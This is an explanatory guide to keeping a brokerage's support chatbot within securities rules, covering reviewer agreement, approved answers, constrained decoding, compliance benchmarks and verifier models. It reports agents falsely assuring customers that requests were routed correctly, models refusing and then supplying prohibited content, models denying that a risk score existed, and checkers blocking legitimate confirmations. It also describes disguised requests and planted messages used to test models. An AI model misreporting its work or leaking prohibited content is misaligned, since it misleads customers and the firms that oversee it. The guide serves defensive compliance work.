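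The brokerage can allow its chatbot to say "Here is every index fund on our platform with fees below 0.1%, cheapest first" if the customer asked for exactly that list. In *Notice to Members 01-23* (2001), which the SEC cites, FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, generally did not count search tools as recommendations when customers set the criteria and the tool did not favour certain securities. The same sentence would be a violation if the chatbot left out other companies' funds, or if it asked about the customer's goals and risk tolerance and then chose the funds itself.

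If a customer asks "Can I keep my index fund?", the chatbot may answer "Yes, you can keep your index fund if you move to a retirement account here." FINRA distinguishes between a call centre telling customers that they may keep an investment and telling them that they should. If the customer had asked "Should I keep it?", a bare "yes" would be an explicit recommendation to hold the fund.

With these examples, the brokerage can complete the requirement:

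- **Trigger:** a reply that concerns a security, a type of security, an account type or an investment strategy.
- **Forbidden:** anything a reasonable customer would take as a suggestion to buy, sell or hold a security, to open or move an account, or to adopt a strategy.
- **Evidence:** the reply, the whole conversation before it, any customer data the model used and, for a list, the full range it came from.
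- **Severity:** high.
- **Owner:** a named principal.
- **Examples:** the four replies above, with the changes that would reverse the verdict.

Reviewers should ignore disclaimers when they apply R3. According to the 2001 notice, a firm cannot avoid its obligations by adding a disclaimer to a message that customers would reasonably view as a recommendation, so a reply that fails R3 still fails if it includes "this is not investment advice".

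A strict version of R3 will also block some harmless education, which the SEC said it did not want Regulation Best Interest to stifle. That seems acceptable for a support chatbot, because FINRA advises firms to be conservative when they rely on its exclusion for educational material, and an employee can always answer the question instead.

### Checking that two reviewers agree

The brokerage can test the new R3 by giving two compliance reviewers the same replies, with the conversations around them, and asking each to flag violations without consulting the other. Suppose that they label 200 replies:

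| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer clears |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer flags** | 10 | 5 |
| **First reviewer clears** | 5 | 180 |

They agree on 190 replies, or 95%. But most of the replies are obviously fine, so two reviewers who flagged replies at random would agree on most of them too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

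κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Each reviewer flags 15 replies (7.5%) and clears 185 (92.5%). By chance, both would flag a reply with probability 0.075² and both would clear it with probability 0.925², so chance agreement, pₑ, is about 0.861. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.861) / (1 − 0.861), or about 0.64.

That agreement is well above chance but not very reassuring. Of the 20 replies that at least one reviewer flagged, both flagged only half. If each had flagged ten replies with no overlap, they would still have agreed on 90% of the sample, but kappa would have been about −0.05.

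Kappa is also unstable when violations are rare. If both reviewers had flagged two of the replies they disagreed on, kappa would have risen from 0.64 to 0.73. The sample should therefore include plenty of borderline replies, and the brokerage should not compare kappas from samples with very different violation rates. The ten disputed replies are more useful than the kappa score. The owner of R3 decides each one, amends the requirement or its examples, and has the reviewers label a new batch. Even with a high kappa, the reviewers could all be misreading the requirement in the same way.

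Agreement between reviewers can be far lower than 0.64. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) asked expert annotators to rate simulated conversations about product returns on five-point scales. Pairs of annotators gave the same score only 23% of the time, although 72% of scores were within one point of each other. Most values of a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, were no better than chance. Borkakoty and colleagues attribute this to real ambiguity in the cases. The five-point scale probably contributed, since people who agree on the direction can still disagree on the degree. A yes-or-no question about one requirement avoids that problem.

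Language models can provide a cheaper first screening for unclear rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gave a panel of models the same rules and treated disagreement among them as a sign that a rule was unclear. Rewriting the unclear rules and adding instructions on how to interpret the rules each made the panel's verdicts more consistent on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. Such a panel can find ambiguous wording before compliance reviewers spend time on it, but it cannot determine which reading the firm intended.

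### Gaps and contradictions in the policy

Some disputes arise because the policy has no answer. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, tests each clause for scope, boundary, composition and assumption. For R5, the brokerage would ask:

- **Scope:** does R5 cover a complaint about another company's payment app?
- **Boundary:** is "this is ridiculous" a complaint?
- **Composition:** what should the chatbot do if a help page tells customers to report trading errors through a web form?
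- **Assumption:** is an employee available at three in the morning?

Cao found 15 such problems in τ²-bench's airline policy and two in its retail policy by reading the text alone. The airline doesn't let customers change flights on its cheapest tickets, but it does let them upgrade the cabin. The policy doesn't specify whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight, and some of the agents Cao tested attempted this while others refused. The retail gaps caused no trouble because the ordering software rejected any further change to an order that had already been modified, however the model interpreted the policy.

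*DRIP-R* uses Amazon's actual return policy, which requires items to be in "unused condition" but doesn't define what that means for each product. Four models handled 400 scenarios that depended on ambiguities like this one, and all four reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of them. Repeated runs of a single model matched in 28.6% to 69.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, so a customer's refund could depend on which run they got. When a chatbot resolves an ambiguity without flagging it, it applies a policy that nobody at the firm has approved.

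Newer models still have this problem. Devanathan and colleagues deleted the clause that named the team responsible for a certain kind of request. The agents should then have left the field alone or handed the ticket to a person. Agents made by six of the seven AI builders failed every affected ticket. They sent the requests to a team named only in a retired note and assured customers that the right people had them.

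The brokerage's chatbot should hand over any case that the policy does not settle and log the gap for the requirement's owner. The owner should then both decide the case and amend the requirement. The maintainers of τ²-bench's successor revised individual test tasks but left the airline's policy unchanged. Cao points out that they allowed the upgrade-then-change route in one task and refused it in another.

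A model can suggest the amendment. *PolicyBank* (2026) instructs a model to write notes clarifying the intended behaviour wherever a policy is ambiguous or too restrictive. These notes are useful drafts, but if they take effect without the policy owner's approval, the model is again making policy.

For contradictions between rules, He and colleagues describe two methods that lawyers use. The first is to rank the rules and follow the higher one. The brokerage could put SEC and FINRA rules first, its own policy second and its help pages last, so that R5 would override the page about the web form. The second is to give neither provision effect if two that were adopted together truly contradict each other. In that case, a chatbot would hand the conversation to an employee.

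Contradictions between old and new documents are easier to handle if the documents have dates. In Devanathan and colleagues' tests, adding archived and draft pages that contradicted the current rules did little harm, but those pages were clearly marked. Companies' real documents often contradict each other without such marking, so the brokerage should label or remove superseded pages before the chatbot can retrieve them.

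## Limiting what the chatbot can write

Checking a reply against R3 is hard because a language model can phrase a recommendation in many ways. The brokerage can avoid much of this checking by restricting what the chatbot can write. Designs range from a chatbot that only picks from texts a principal has approved to one that writes freely, limited only by its instructions. Looser designs can answer more questions, but the firm can guarantee less about the answers.

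### Approved answers

Bank of America launched its assistant, Erica, in its mobile app in 2018 (Lazzaro, 2026, *Inside Bank of America's 'build once' AI strategy*). Erica analyses the words of a question and selects a reply "from a pre-defined set of answers" (Bank of America, *Get the answers you need*). It uses no large language model. American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people* describes a library of more than 700 "intents", each a curated answer or workflow. Hari Gopalkrishnan, the bank's chief technology and information officer, told American Banker that language models that avoid false statements 98% of the time are still not accurate enough for a bank. In July, Bank of America (2026) announced that it had added generative AI to EricaAssist, a tool for employees who serve clients, so the model's output still does not go directly to customers.

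This design guarantees only the wording of the replies. Compliance staff can read all 700 texts before any customer does, and their findings hold until someone edits a text. But the software can still choose the wrong text. Suppose a customer with a margin account asks the brokerage's chatbot, "Can I lose more than I put in?" The software matches the question to an answer about ordinary cash accounts: "No, you can't lose more than you invested." A principal approved that text for people who pay the full price of their shares. This customer has borrowed part of the price, so the reply is false.

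The brokerage can limit the damage by writing each answer so that it stays true even if it goes to the wrong customer. "You can lose more than you invested in a margin account, but not in a cash account" would have been safe for customers with either type of account. Answers that begin with a bare "yes" or "no" are the most dangerous, because their meaning depends on a question their writer never saw.

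Matching software typically scores each candidate text and sends the one with the highest score. The firm can also set a minimum score and send the customer to an employee when no text reaches it. Suppose 50,000 questions arrive in a month. With a low minimum, the chatbot might answer 90% of them and send the wrong text in 2% of its answers, or 900 times. With a higher minimum, it might answer 70% and send the wrong text in 0.5% of its answers, or 175 times, but employees would have to handle 15,000 questions instead of 5,000.

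As another safeguard, Erica often responds to a typed question with a list of common questions. Customers pick the closest one, so they can notice a mismatch before reading the answer. If nothing fits, Erica suggests related topics or offers to connect them with a member of staff.

The share of inquiries an approved library can cover depends on the customers. Bank of America (2025) reported that more than 98% of Erica's users find the information they need. That figure does not measure how often Erica picks the right text, because a customer may be satisfied with a plausible wrong answer. The bank's version for corporate clients, CashPro Chat, resolves about 43% of inquiries without a human. At that rate, the brokerage's employees would handle about 28,500 conversations a month, though corporate clients may well ask harder questions than retail investors.

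A language model can help expand the library without writing to customers. Ask Merrill, a related tool for the bank's financial advisers, has about 10,000 answers. American Banker reports that the bank is testing generative AI to draft more, with a person reviewing and approving each one.

### Templates filled from account data

A template is an approved text with gaps that a program fills in, such as "We refunded [amount] to your account ending [last four digits] on [date]." Unlike a fixed text, it can tell customers their own balance. Erica handles payments in a similar way. If a customer asks to send Jorge $20 for last week's lunch, Erica finds Jorge in the contact list, fills in the amount and the memo, and shows the result for the customer to confirm.

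The words around the gaps in a template are as certain as those of an approved answer, and values copied from records are as accurate as those records. If an ordinary program copies the amount from the refund record, the message can't report a refund that never happened, but if the language model fills the gap, it may write the amount the customer demanded.

Even when the data are correct, a template that is true for most values may be false for a few. "You can withdraw your balance of $[amount] at any time" makes no sense for a balance of −$40 and may be false if a deposit hasn't cleared. A reviewer therefore has to read each template with zero, negative, missing and very large values filled in. A gap that accepts free text is riskier. If the brokerage's template includes a fund description in which the sponsor has written "an ideal choice for younger savers", the chatbot will send a recommendation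 inside an approved message. Gaps should accept only numbers, dates and items from a fixed list.

### Constrained decoding

In constrained decoding, a language model writes the reply, but software prevents it from leaving a defined set of possible texts. The set is usually defined by a grammar, which here means a formal list of rules for building permitted texts, like the rules that determine whether a date or an email address is well formed. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes the general procedure, which repeats for every token:

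1. The model computes its next-token probabilities as usual.
2. A checker finds the tokens after which a complete, permitted text is still possible. Call this set A.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and draws the next token from them.

If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, given everything written so far, the new probability is

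q(v) = p(v) / α if v is in A, and 0 otherwise, where α = Σ p(w) over all tokens w in A

Suppose the brokerage wants short answers, so its grammar permits only "Yes." and "No." The customer with the margin account asks again about losing more than they put in. The model's first step might look like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.30 | yes | 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50 |
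| No | 0.30 | yes | 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50 |
| That | 0.40 | no | 0 |

The grammar requires the second token to be a full stop. Suppose the model gives the full stop a probability of 0.9 after "Yes". After "No", it gives the full stop only 0.1 and a comma 0.9, because the likely continuation was "No, unless you trade on margin". The grammar rules out the comma, so the full stop gets a probability of 1 in both cases, and half the time the customer receives "No." without the exception for margin trading.

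Without the constraint, the model would have written exactly "No." with probability 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03 and "Yes." with probability 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27. Only one in ten of the permitted replies would have been the false "No." The procedure raised that to one in two, because at the first step it could not take into account how unlikely the reply was to end after "No". *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that masking tokens one at a time can give different probabilities from the model's own, restricted to the permitted texts. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the distortion is greatest when α is small, that is, when the model would mostly have written something the grammar forbids.

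*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) proposes a correction that aims to restore the model's own proportions of replies. In the example, a perfect correction would bring the flat "No." back down to one reply in ten, but no lower, because such methods don't change the model's underlying probabilities. If the model is wrong about margin, the corrected reply will still be wrong, even though it is correctly formatted.

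The guarantee is still real because masking removes a forbidden token, while prompts and training only make it less likely, as *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out. However, the guarantee applies only to completed texts and does not ensure that the model will finish. This matters for R4. If a grammar requires every reply about options to end with a risk statement, and the software cuts replies off at 200 tokens, a long reply may lose the risk statement, so the statement should come first.

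A chatbot can follow rules about wording and still write a reply that breaks policy. If the brokerage banned the names of all funds and the word "recommend", the chatbot could still write "most people your age go for the second one on that list". Word bans can also block harmless replies, as a ban on "buy" would block "You can't buy shares while the market is closed". Requiring a risk sentence doesn't make a reply balanced if the next sentence is "but that hardly ever happens".

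Constrained decoding is most useful in a support chatbot when the permitted texts are very short. The grammar can allow only the labels of approved answers, so that the model reads the customer's message and writes a label such as "MARGIN-LOSSES", and a program sends the matching text. This combines a language model's ability to interpret unusual phrasing with wording that a person has reviewed. The list needs a label for "none of these", because otherwise the grammar would force the model to choose an answer even when none fits.

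### Free text under a written policy

Many questions have no approved answer, and the firm may want the model to write one. The firm can put the policy in the system prompt, retrieve relevant policy passages for each question, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of compliant replies. The firm has to test each method to find out how well it works.

In *COMPASS*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) invented eight organisations, including a bank, a clinic network and a car maker, and wrote a list of permitted and prohibited topics for each. They put the policies into system prompts for seven models and sent 5,920 questions. Some asked plainly for something permitted or prohibited. Others were permitted but looked suspicious, or were prohibited but disguised, for instance as a hypothetical. A reply to a prohibited request passed only if it explicitly refused and broke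 no other rule.

The models correctly handled 97.5% to 99.8% of the plain permitted requests, but only 13% to 40% of the plain prohibited ones and 3% to 20% of the disguised requests. Under the bank's policy, which prohibits investment recommendations much as R3 does, they correctly handled 14% to 34% of the plain prohibited requests.

A somewhat earlier test gave a much better impression of some of the same models. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, built 21 assistants with narrow purposes, such as scheduling medical appointments or answering questions about a bank. They measured how often each one accepted questions within its purpose and refused questions outside it. The outside questions were multiple-choice items from a general-knowledge test, first in their plain form and then rewritten by another model to look relevant. These are the shares of forbidden questions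 that four models handled correctly:

| Model | COMPASS, plain | COMPASS, disguised | OffTopicEval, plain | OffTopicEval, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13% | 3% | 98% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27% | 18% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40% | 19% | 94% | 18% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. A chemistry question clearly doesn't belong in a conversation with a bank, but a request for investment advice looks like bank business, and only the policy rules it out. *COMPASS* also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and scored replies more strictly. One of its system prompts tells the chatbot to "politely redirect" customers who raise prohibited topics, yet a reply that did so without an explicit refusal could fail even if it contained no prohibited content. The scores therefore shouldn't be read as violation rates, but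 most of the failures that Choi and colleagues examined were real violations. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 failed on disguised requests, they usually wrote a refusal and then supplied the prohibited content.

Lei and colleagues combine acceptance and refusal into a single score, the harmonic mean of the two rates:

score = 2 × AR × RR / (AR + RR)

AR is the share of legitimate questions that the assistant accepts, and RR is the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised questions. GPT-5 accepted 99.05% of legitimate questions and had an average refusal rate of 80.9%, for a score of 89. It earned that score even though it answered more than a third of the disguised questions, so a firm should look at the separate rates.

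One failure can also lead to more. Lei and colleagues took conversations in which a model had wrongly answered a disguised question and continued them with other forbidden questions. As a human resources assistant, Llama 3.3 had refused 69% of disguised questions, but after one wrong answer it refused only 3%. The earlier answer had set a precedent because it was now part of the text the model was continuing.

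### Several rules at once

These tests mostly apply one rule at a time, but a single customer question can involve several. For example, "What's my margin balance, and should I use more of it?" involves R1, R3 and R4. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 exchanges with deployed chatbots and found that 47.6% involved more than one policy, and that errors were about three times as common in those exchanges.

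They then created 30 fictional companies with 882 rules, put each company's rules in a system prompt, and wrote 900 requests that each involved at least two rules. For each request, they specified in advance what a correct reply had to include and avoid. Five of the models also answered questions that tested the same rules separately. Their error rates were 2% to 4% on single rules and 16% to 49% when the rules applied together. Longer requests caused hardly more errors than shorter ones, so the difficulty seems to come from having to apply several rules at once.

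GPT-5.5 did best of the nine models in the full test, with errors in 15.9% of replies. It failed on 18% of the requests that required a condition to be met first, as in R1, while the other models failed on up to 57%. On requests that had to go to another channel, as complaints do under R5, the models failed on 17% to 53%. Failing replies typically met one part of the requirement and missed the other, for example by including prohibited information along with the permitted information.

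Liu and colleagues designed the requests to provoke errors, so ordinary customers' requests would cause fewer. When they had a model write test questions from the policies without their method for finding difficult combinations, the error rate was only 4%. However, the model that graded the replies missed 30% of the errors that human graders found.

Newer models still have this problem. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tested 19 models, and Claude Opus 5.5 committed a violation in 26 of 120 runs. Some of the tasks contained planted messages meant to mislead the model, so this is also a hard test. Across all the models, false claims were the most common violation, occurring in 290 runs, while only 13 runs involved an action against policy. In one task, twelve models told a customer the account's renewal risk score, which they should not have disclosed. Others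 falsely said that no such score existed. A compliant reply would have neither disclosed the score nor denied that it existed, and a longer list of prohibitions would not necessarily have produced one.

### Better prompts, retrieval and training

In tests by Choi and colleagues, strengthening the prompt by telling models to immediately refuse prohibited requests changed most scores by only a point or two, sometimes downwards. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt helped more. Claude Sonnet 4's score on disguised requests rose from 20% to 34%, but its score on permitted questions that looked suspicious fell from 93% to 87%.

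Lei and colleagues added a sentence after each customer message that told the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. Llama 3.3 then refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. The same sentence made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, reject 43% of legitimate questions. A firm can't assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on another, or on the next version of the same model.

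Retrieval had no consistent effect in *COMPASS*. With retrieved documents, the share of plain prohibited requests handled correctly rose from 22% to 38% for Claude Sonnet 4 but fell from 37% to 29% for Llama 3.3. The documents gave background on each organisation's field, and the policy was already in the prompt. The result is therefore weak evidence about policies too long for the prompt. For those, retrieval may be the only way to give the model the relevant rule, and a failed search would then leave the model without it.

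Training looks more promising. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on seven of their organisations and tested it on the eighth, a telecoms company. Its score on disguised prohibited requests rose from 0% to about 60%, with little loss on permitted ones. The model had evidently learned something general about obeying a company's prohibitions. But the training and test questions came from the same procedure and used the same six kinds of disguise, so the model might do worse against customers who try other tricks. It also still failed on about 40% of the disguised requests, so it needs something else to block prohibited replies.

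They also tried a small model that screened each customer's message before the chatbot received it. This raised scores to about 97% on plain prohibited requests and to between 54% and 61% on disguised ones. But it also blocked many permitted questions that looked suspicious, so the chatbots handled only 35% to 38% of those correctly. These results don't cover checks on the finished draft, which can take the reply into account.

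### A design for each of the brokerage's rules

The brokerage can let the chatbot write freely about a short list of subjects, such as finding a tax form or updating the app, and use approved answers or templates for everything else. The list should name the permitted subjects, because if it named the forbidden ones, the chatbot would answer in free text any question that the software failed to recognise.

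- R1 (identity check): use templates for all account information, filled by a program after the check. The model should not receive the account data before then, since it can't reveal a balance that it has never been given.
- R2 (refund limit): use a template filled from the refund record, because free text could tell a customer "I've refunded your $80" after the refund program had refused.
- R3 (no recommendations): use approved answers for every question about securities, account types and strategies, with the model choosing only a label. "None of these" leads to an employee.
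- R4 (risks of margin and options): use approved answers that state the risks in the main text, before the benefits. Each answer should also specify which type of account it applies to.
- R5 (complaints): use one approved acknowledgement, followed by a handover. The brokerage should set a low threshold for treating a message as a complaint and accept that employees will receive some that are merely grumpy. A permanent "make a complaint" button would let customers bypass the model altogether.

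## Checking drafts and actions with a second model

A free-text reply can break a rule even on a permitted subject. For example, a reply about finding a tax form may end with advice to open a retirement account. A second model can check each draft before the customer sees it. The simplest kind is a classifier, which returns only a label or a score. A verifier is a language model that compares a draft or tool call with the written policy and can explain what is wrong.

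### From draft to reply

The software holds the chatbot's draft while the second model checks it, and sends the draft if it passes. If the draft fails, the software can return it to the chatbot for revision, send a fixed, approved fallback reply, or hand the conversation to an employee. In the tax example, the second model could flag the last sentence for recommending an account. The chatbot would delete that sentence, and the customer would still get directions to the form.

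Revision works better when the checker gives a reason. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) tested a small chatbot model on requests that came with explicit instructions. The model followed the instructions 57.3% of the time without a checker, and 63.8% when the paper's verifier, also called DynaGuard, explained the model's mistakes and the model tried again. Three other checkers brought no improvement.

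The firm should limit the number of revisions. Suppose every draft the chatbot writes for some question breaks R3, and the checker misses 5% of such drafts. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of five drafts gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. It is safer to allow one revision and then send a fallback reply.

### Fixed harm categories or the firm's own policy

Many classifiers learn a fixed list of harms, such as violence and self-harm, that doesn't include unauthorised discounts or missing risk statements. Hoover and colleagues built a test called DynaBench from 543 dialogues, each with its own policy, such as a ban on discounts or a 60-day limit on returns. They scored checkers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are violations) and recall (the share of violations that the checker flags).

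| Checker | What it judges by | F1 on HarmBench (conventional harms) | F1 on DynaBench (custom rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3 | Mainly fixed categories | 84.2 | 13.1 |
| WildGuard | Fixed categories | 86.0 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Supplied policy | 83.6 | 70.1 |
| DynaGuard-8B | Supplied policy | 87.0 | 73.1 |

Putting the policy in a fixed-category model's input doesn't solve the problem. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3Guard in *AdaGuard*, and the model's larger version flagged only 6 of the 267 violations in DynaBench.

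OpenAI released its own policy-reading models, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests the models on texts judged under several policies at once. The larger model got every label right for 46.3% of the texts, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5. This measure is strict, since a single wrong label counts as a failure, but it is relevant to a brokerage, which also needs several rules to hold at once.

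Newer verifiers score higher, but mostly on their developers' own tests. On Feng and colleagues' test of agents' actions, their AdaGuard-8B judged 89.5% of cases correctly, compared with 64.1% for DynaGuard-8B. On DynaBench, DynaGuard-8B did better, scoring 80.1% to AdaGuard-8B's 76.8%. *LPG* (2026) says DynaGuard probably overfits to the wording of DynaBench, because its developers trained it on similar data. *SingGuard* (2026) tested whether models follow a policy that forbids something normally considered safe, and the best model reached only 57% accuracy. The brokerage's R3 is this kind of policy, since recommending an index fund is harmless in most other settings.

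OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this policy-reading model for nuanced subjects, or when developers have too few examples to train a classifier. The brokerage will have few labelled violations of R3 at launch, so it should start with a verifier. It can train a classifier later if its reviewers label enough drafts.

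### Delay and text already on the screen

*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a different model of the same name, timed several checkers on the same hardware. LlamaGuard3 took 0.8 seconds per check. DynaGuard-8B took 2.3 seconds, or 6.7 if it wrote out its reasoning first. Moving the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest raised its time from 8 seconds to 63 and lowered its F1 on custom policies from 86.7 to 77.7, so more reasoning is not always worth the wait. These checks were on users' messages rather than chatbots' drafts. Timings also vary greatly with the setup, and *LPG* reports about a quarter of a second for a smaller DynaGuard.

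Kazemi Rad and colleagues trained their model to decide for each rule whether it needs to reason. This cut the average check from 11.6 to 7.5 seconds with no loss of F1 on custom policies. OpenAI uses fast classifiers to select the content that its slower model should examine. It also sometimes runs the slower model in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait, and intervenes if that model finds a problem.

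Background checking is a poor fit for a brokerage because chatbots usually display text as the model generates it, so a customer could read "you can't lose more than you deposit" before the check finishes. Deleting the sentence afterwards would not undo the breach of FINRA's content standards. Checking sentence by sentence would shorten the wait, but a verifier cannot detect a missing risk statement until the reply is complete. The brokerage should hold back the whole draft until the check finishes, a tolerable delay for short support replies. Tool calls should always wait for the check too.

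### The base-rate problem

Most drafts comply, so even an accurate checker can block more compliant drafts than violating ones. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 drafts contain a violation, and that the checker blocks 95% of violating drafts (its sensitivity, or recall) and passes 98% of compliant ones (its specificity). It would block 95 violating drafts and 198 compliant ones.

| | Violating drafts | Compliant drafts |
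|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 198 |
| Sent | 5 | 9,702 |

The 198 compliant drafts are false blocks. If π is the share of drafts that violate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then the share of blocked drafts that really violate is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − c)) = 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0198) ≈ 32%

The checker is still useful, because it reduces violations from 1% of drafts to about 0.05% of the drafts that customers receive. But if the brokerage improved the chatbot until only 0.1% of drafts contained violations, fewer than one in twenty of the drafts the checker blocked would contain one.

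Published precision figures don't show this problem because about half the cases in a typical test are violations. When Feng and colleagues ran DynaGuard-8B on DynaBench, it flagged 184 of 267 violating dialogues and 25 of 276 compliant ones, for a precision of 88%. At the same rates, it would catch 69 of the brokerage's 100 violating drafts and block about 897 compliant ones, so only 7% of its blocks would be correct. DynaBench's dialogues are deliberately difficult, so the checker might do better on ordinary drafts, but the brokerage would have to measure that.

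### Setting the threshold

Many checkers return a score, and the firm chooses the threshold above which the software blocks a draft. Lowering the threshold catches more violations and causes more false blocks. Let p be the probability that a draft violates, C_miss the cost of sending a violation and C_block the cost of a false block. Blocking is worthwhile when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_block, that is, when

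p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

If an unnecessary handover costs $5 and a missed recommendation costs $495, the brokerage should block any draft with more than a 1% chance of breaking R3. A rule about tone could have a much higher threshold. The formula works only with true probabilities, and a model's score of 0.01 may not mean a 1% chance, so the firm should first compare scores with human verdicts on its own drafts. Some statistical methods can also choose a threshold that limits the miss rate, provided their assumptions about future drafts hold.

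If a conversation contains four compliant drafts and each has an independent 2% chance of being falsely blocked, about 7.8% of such conversations will include at least one false block, or roughly 3,900 conversations a month at the brokerage's volume. A successful revision may delay the customer by only a few seconds. But a fallback reply can be expensive if the customer is trying to stop a mistaken transfer and no employee is available, so $5 may be far too low an estimate for some subjects.

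### PolicyGuard checks each account change

PolicyGuard, which Kang and colleagues published in June 2026, checks any tool call an agent requests that would change something, such as a booking, but not lookups. The verifier reads the requested call, the full policy, a checklist for that tool and the whole conversation, including earlier tool results. It is instructed to trust facts only if a tool result confirms them.

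The verifier marks each checklist item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent one to three sentences on what is wrong and what to do next, for example that the agent must offer travel insurance before booking. The agent can then complete the step and try again.

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, with the same model as agent and verifier. They report pass^4, the probability that an agent completes the same task correctly in all of four independent trials:

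| Agent | No verifier | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

ToolGuard turns the policy into program code that cannot read the dialogue. It made two of the three agents worse because it blocked many legitimate changes. With PolicyGuard, all three agents in every trial correctly handled the 24 tasks that required a refusal. GPT 5.4 did no better than before on the 26 tasks that required a change, and it completed five of them in all four trials.

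Two further experiments help explain the gains. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own calls against the same policy and checklist, pass^4 rose only to 0.50, so a second look alone doesn't account for the separate verifier's full benefit. Kang and colleagues also tested a version without the checklist. When they removed the dialogue from the verifier's input, successes on tasks that required a change fell from 27 of 104 runs to none, because the verifier could no longer check whether the customer had agreed.

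PolicyGuard has no numerical threshold, but its instructions similarly affect how often it blocks calls. A strict version, which had only the checklist and had to block if any item was unmet, blocked 60% of calls. The standard version also had the full policy and treated the checklist as guidance. It blocked 44% of calls, completed more of the required changes and was just as reliable at refusing.

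PolicyGuard still blocked some calls that it clearly should have allowed. One customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the verifier rejected the call because the reply was not literally "yes". Gemini completed that task in all four trials without PolicyGuard, but in only one with it.

The median delay for a passed check ranged from 7.9 to 19.2 seconds, depending on the model. A smaller verifier reduced GPT 5.4's delay to 2.6 seconds but lowered its pass^4 from 0.58 to 0.52.

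### Why checking actions misses omitted steps

A chatbot that answers a complaint as if it were a technical question breaks R5 without making a tool call, so PolicyGuard would never run. PolicyGuide (Kang et al., August 2026) proves a general version of this point.

Call a partial conversation valid if it can still end in full compliance with the policy. Let τ be a valid partial conversation and e the agent's next message or action. The pair (τ, e) is a first deviation if adding e to τ makes compliance impossible. Let D be the set of all first deviations that could occur, and C the subset in which a verifier runs after τ but before e takes effect. Even a verifier that never makes a mistake can guarantee a valid conversation only if

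C = D

If any deviation lies outside C, the agent can commit it unchecked, and no later check can make the conversation valid again. A verifier that runs only on account changes therefore gives this guarantee only if every possible first deviation is an account change, which is clearly not the case for R4 and R5.

### PolicyGuide follows the whole procedure

PolicyGuide first uses a language model to turn the policy into a workflow graph, a map of the required steps and the choices between them. The airline's graph has 158 nodes. Kang and colleagues checked the graphs by hand against the policies but did not edit the graphs.

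The verifier then runs each time the customer writes, before the agent responds. It reads the policy, the graph, the conversation and a saved record of how far each request has progressed. For each request, it follows the graph from the saved position to the first step the agent has not completed, then sends that step to the agent as its next instruction. Customers' messages can establish what they want and agree to, but facts about eligibility need support from a tool result.

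With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, pass^4 on τ²-bench was:

| Domain | No verifier | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Retail | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Telecom | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

The large gain is in telecom, where 27 of the 50 requirements depend on the order of steps, compared with 2 of 43 in airline and 1 of 28 in retail. An agent diagnosing a phone fault must tell the customer what to try, wait for the result and test again, often without changing the account. The differences between the two verifiers on airline and retail tasks could be due to chance.

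Removing either the graph or the separate verifier roughly halved PolicyGuide's score on a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks. The score fell from 0.68 to 0.35 when the verifier had the policy but not the graph, and to 0.33 when the agent had the graph but no verifier.

An agent can reach the correct outcome even if it skips a required step. Kang and colleagues checked 160 telecom runs per system for both the final outcome and the required order of steps. PolicyGuide reached the right outcome in 142 runs but followed the whole procedure in only 90. The corresponding counts were 88 and 21 for PolicyGuard, and 79 and 28 for the agent alone. For a rule about order, such as R1, the relevant figure is the number of runs that followed the whole procedure.

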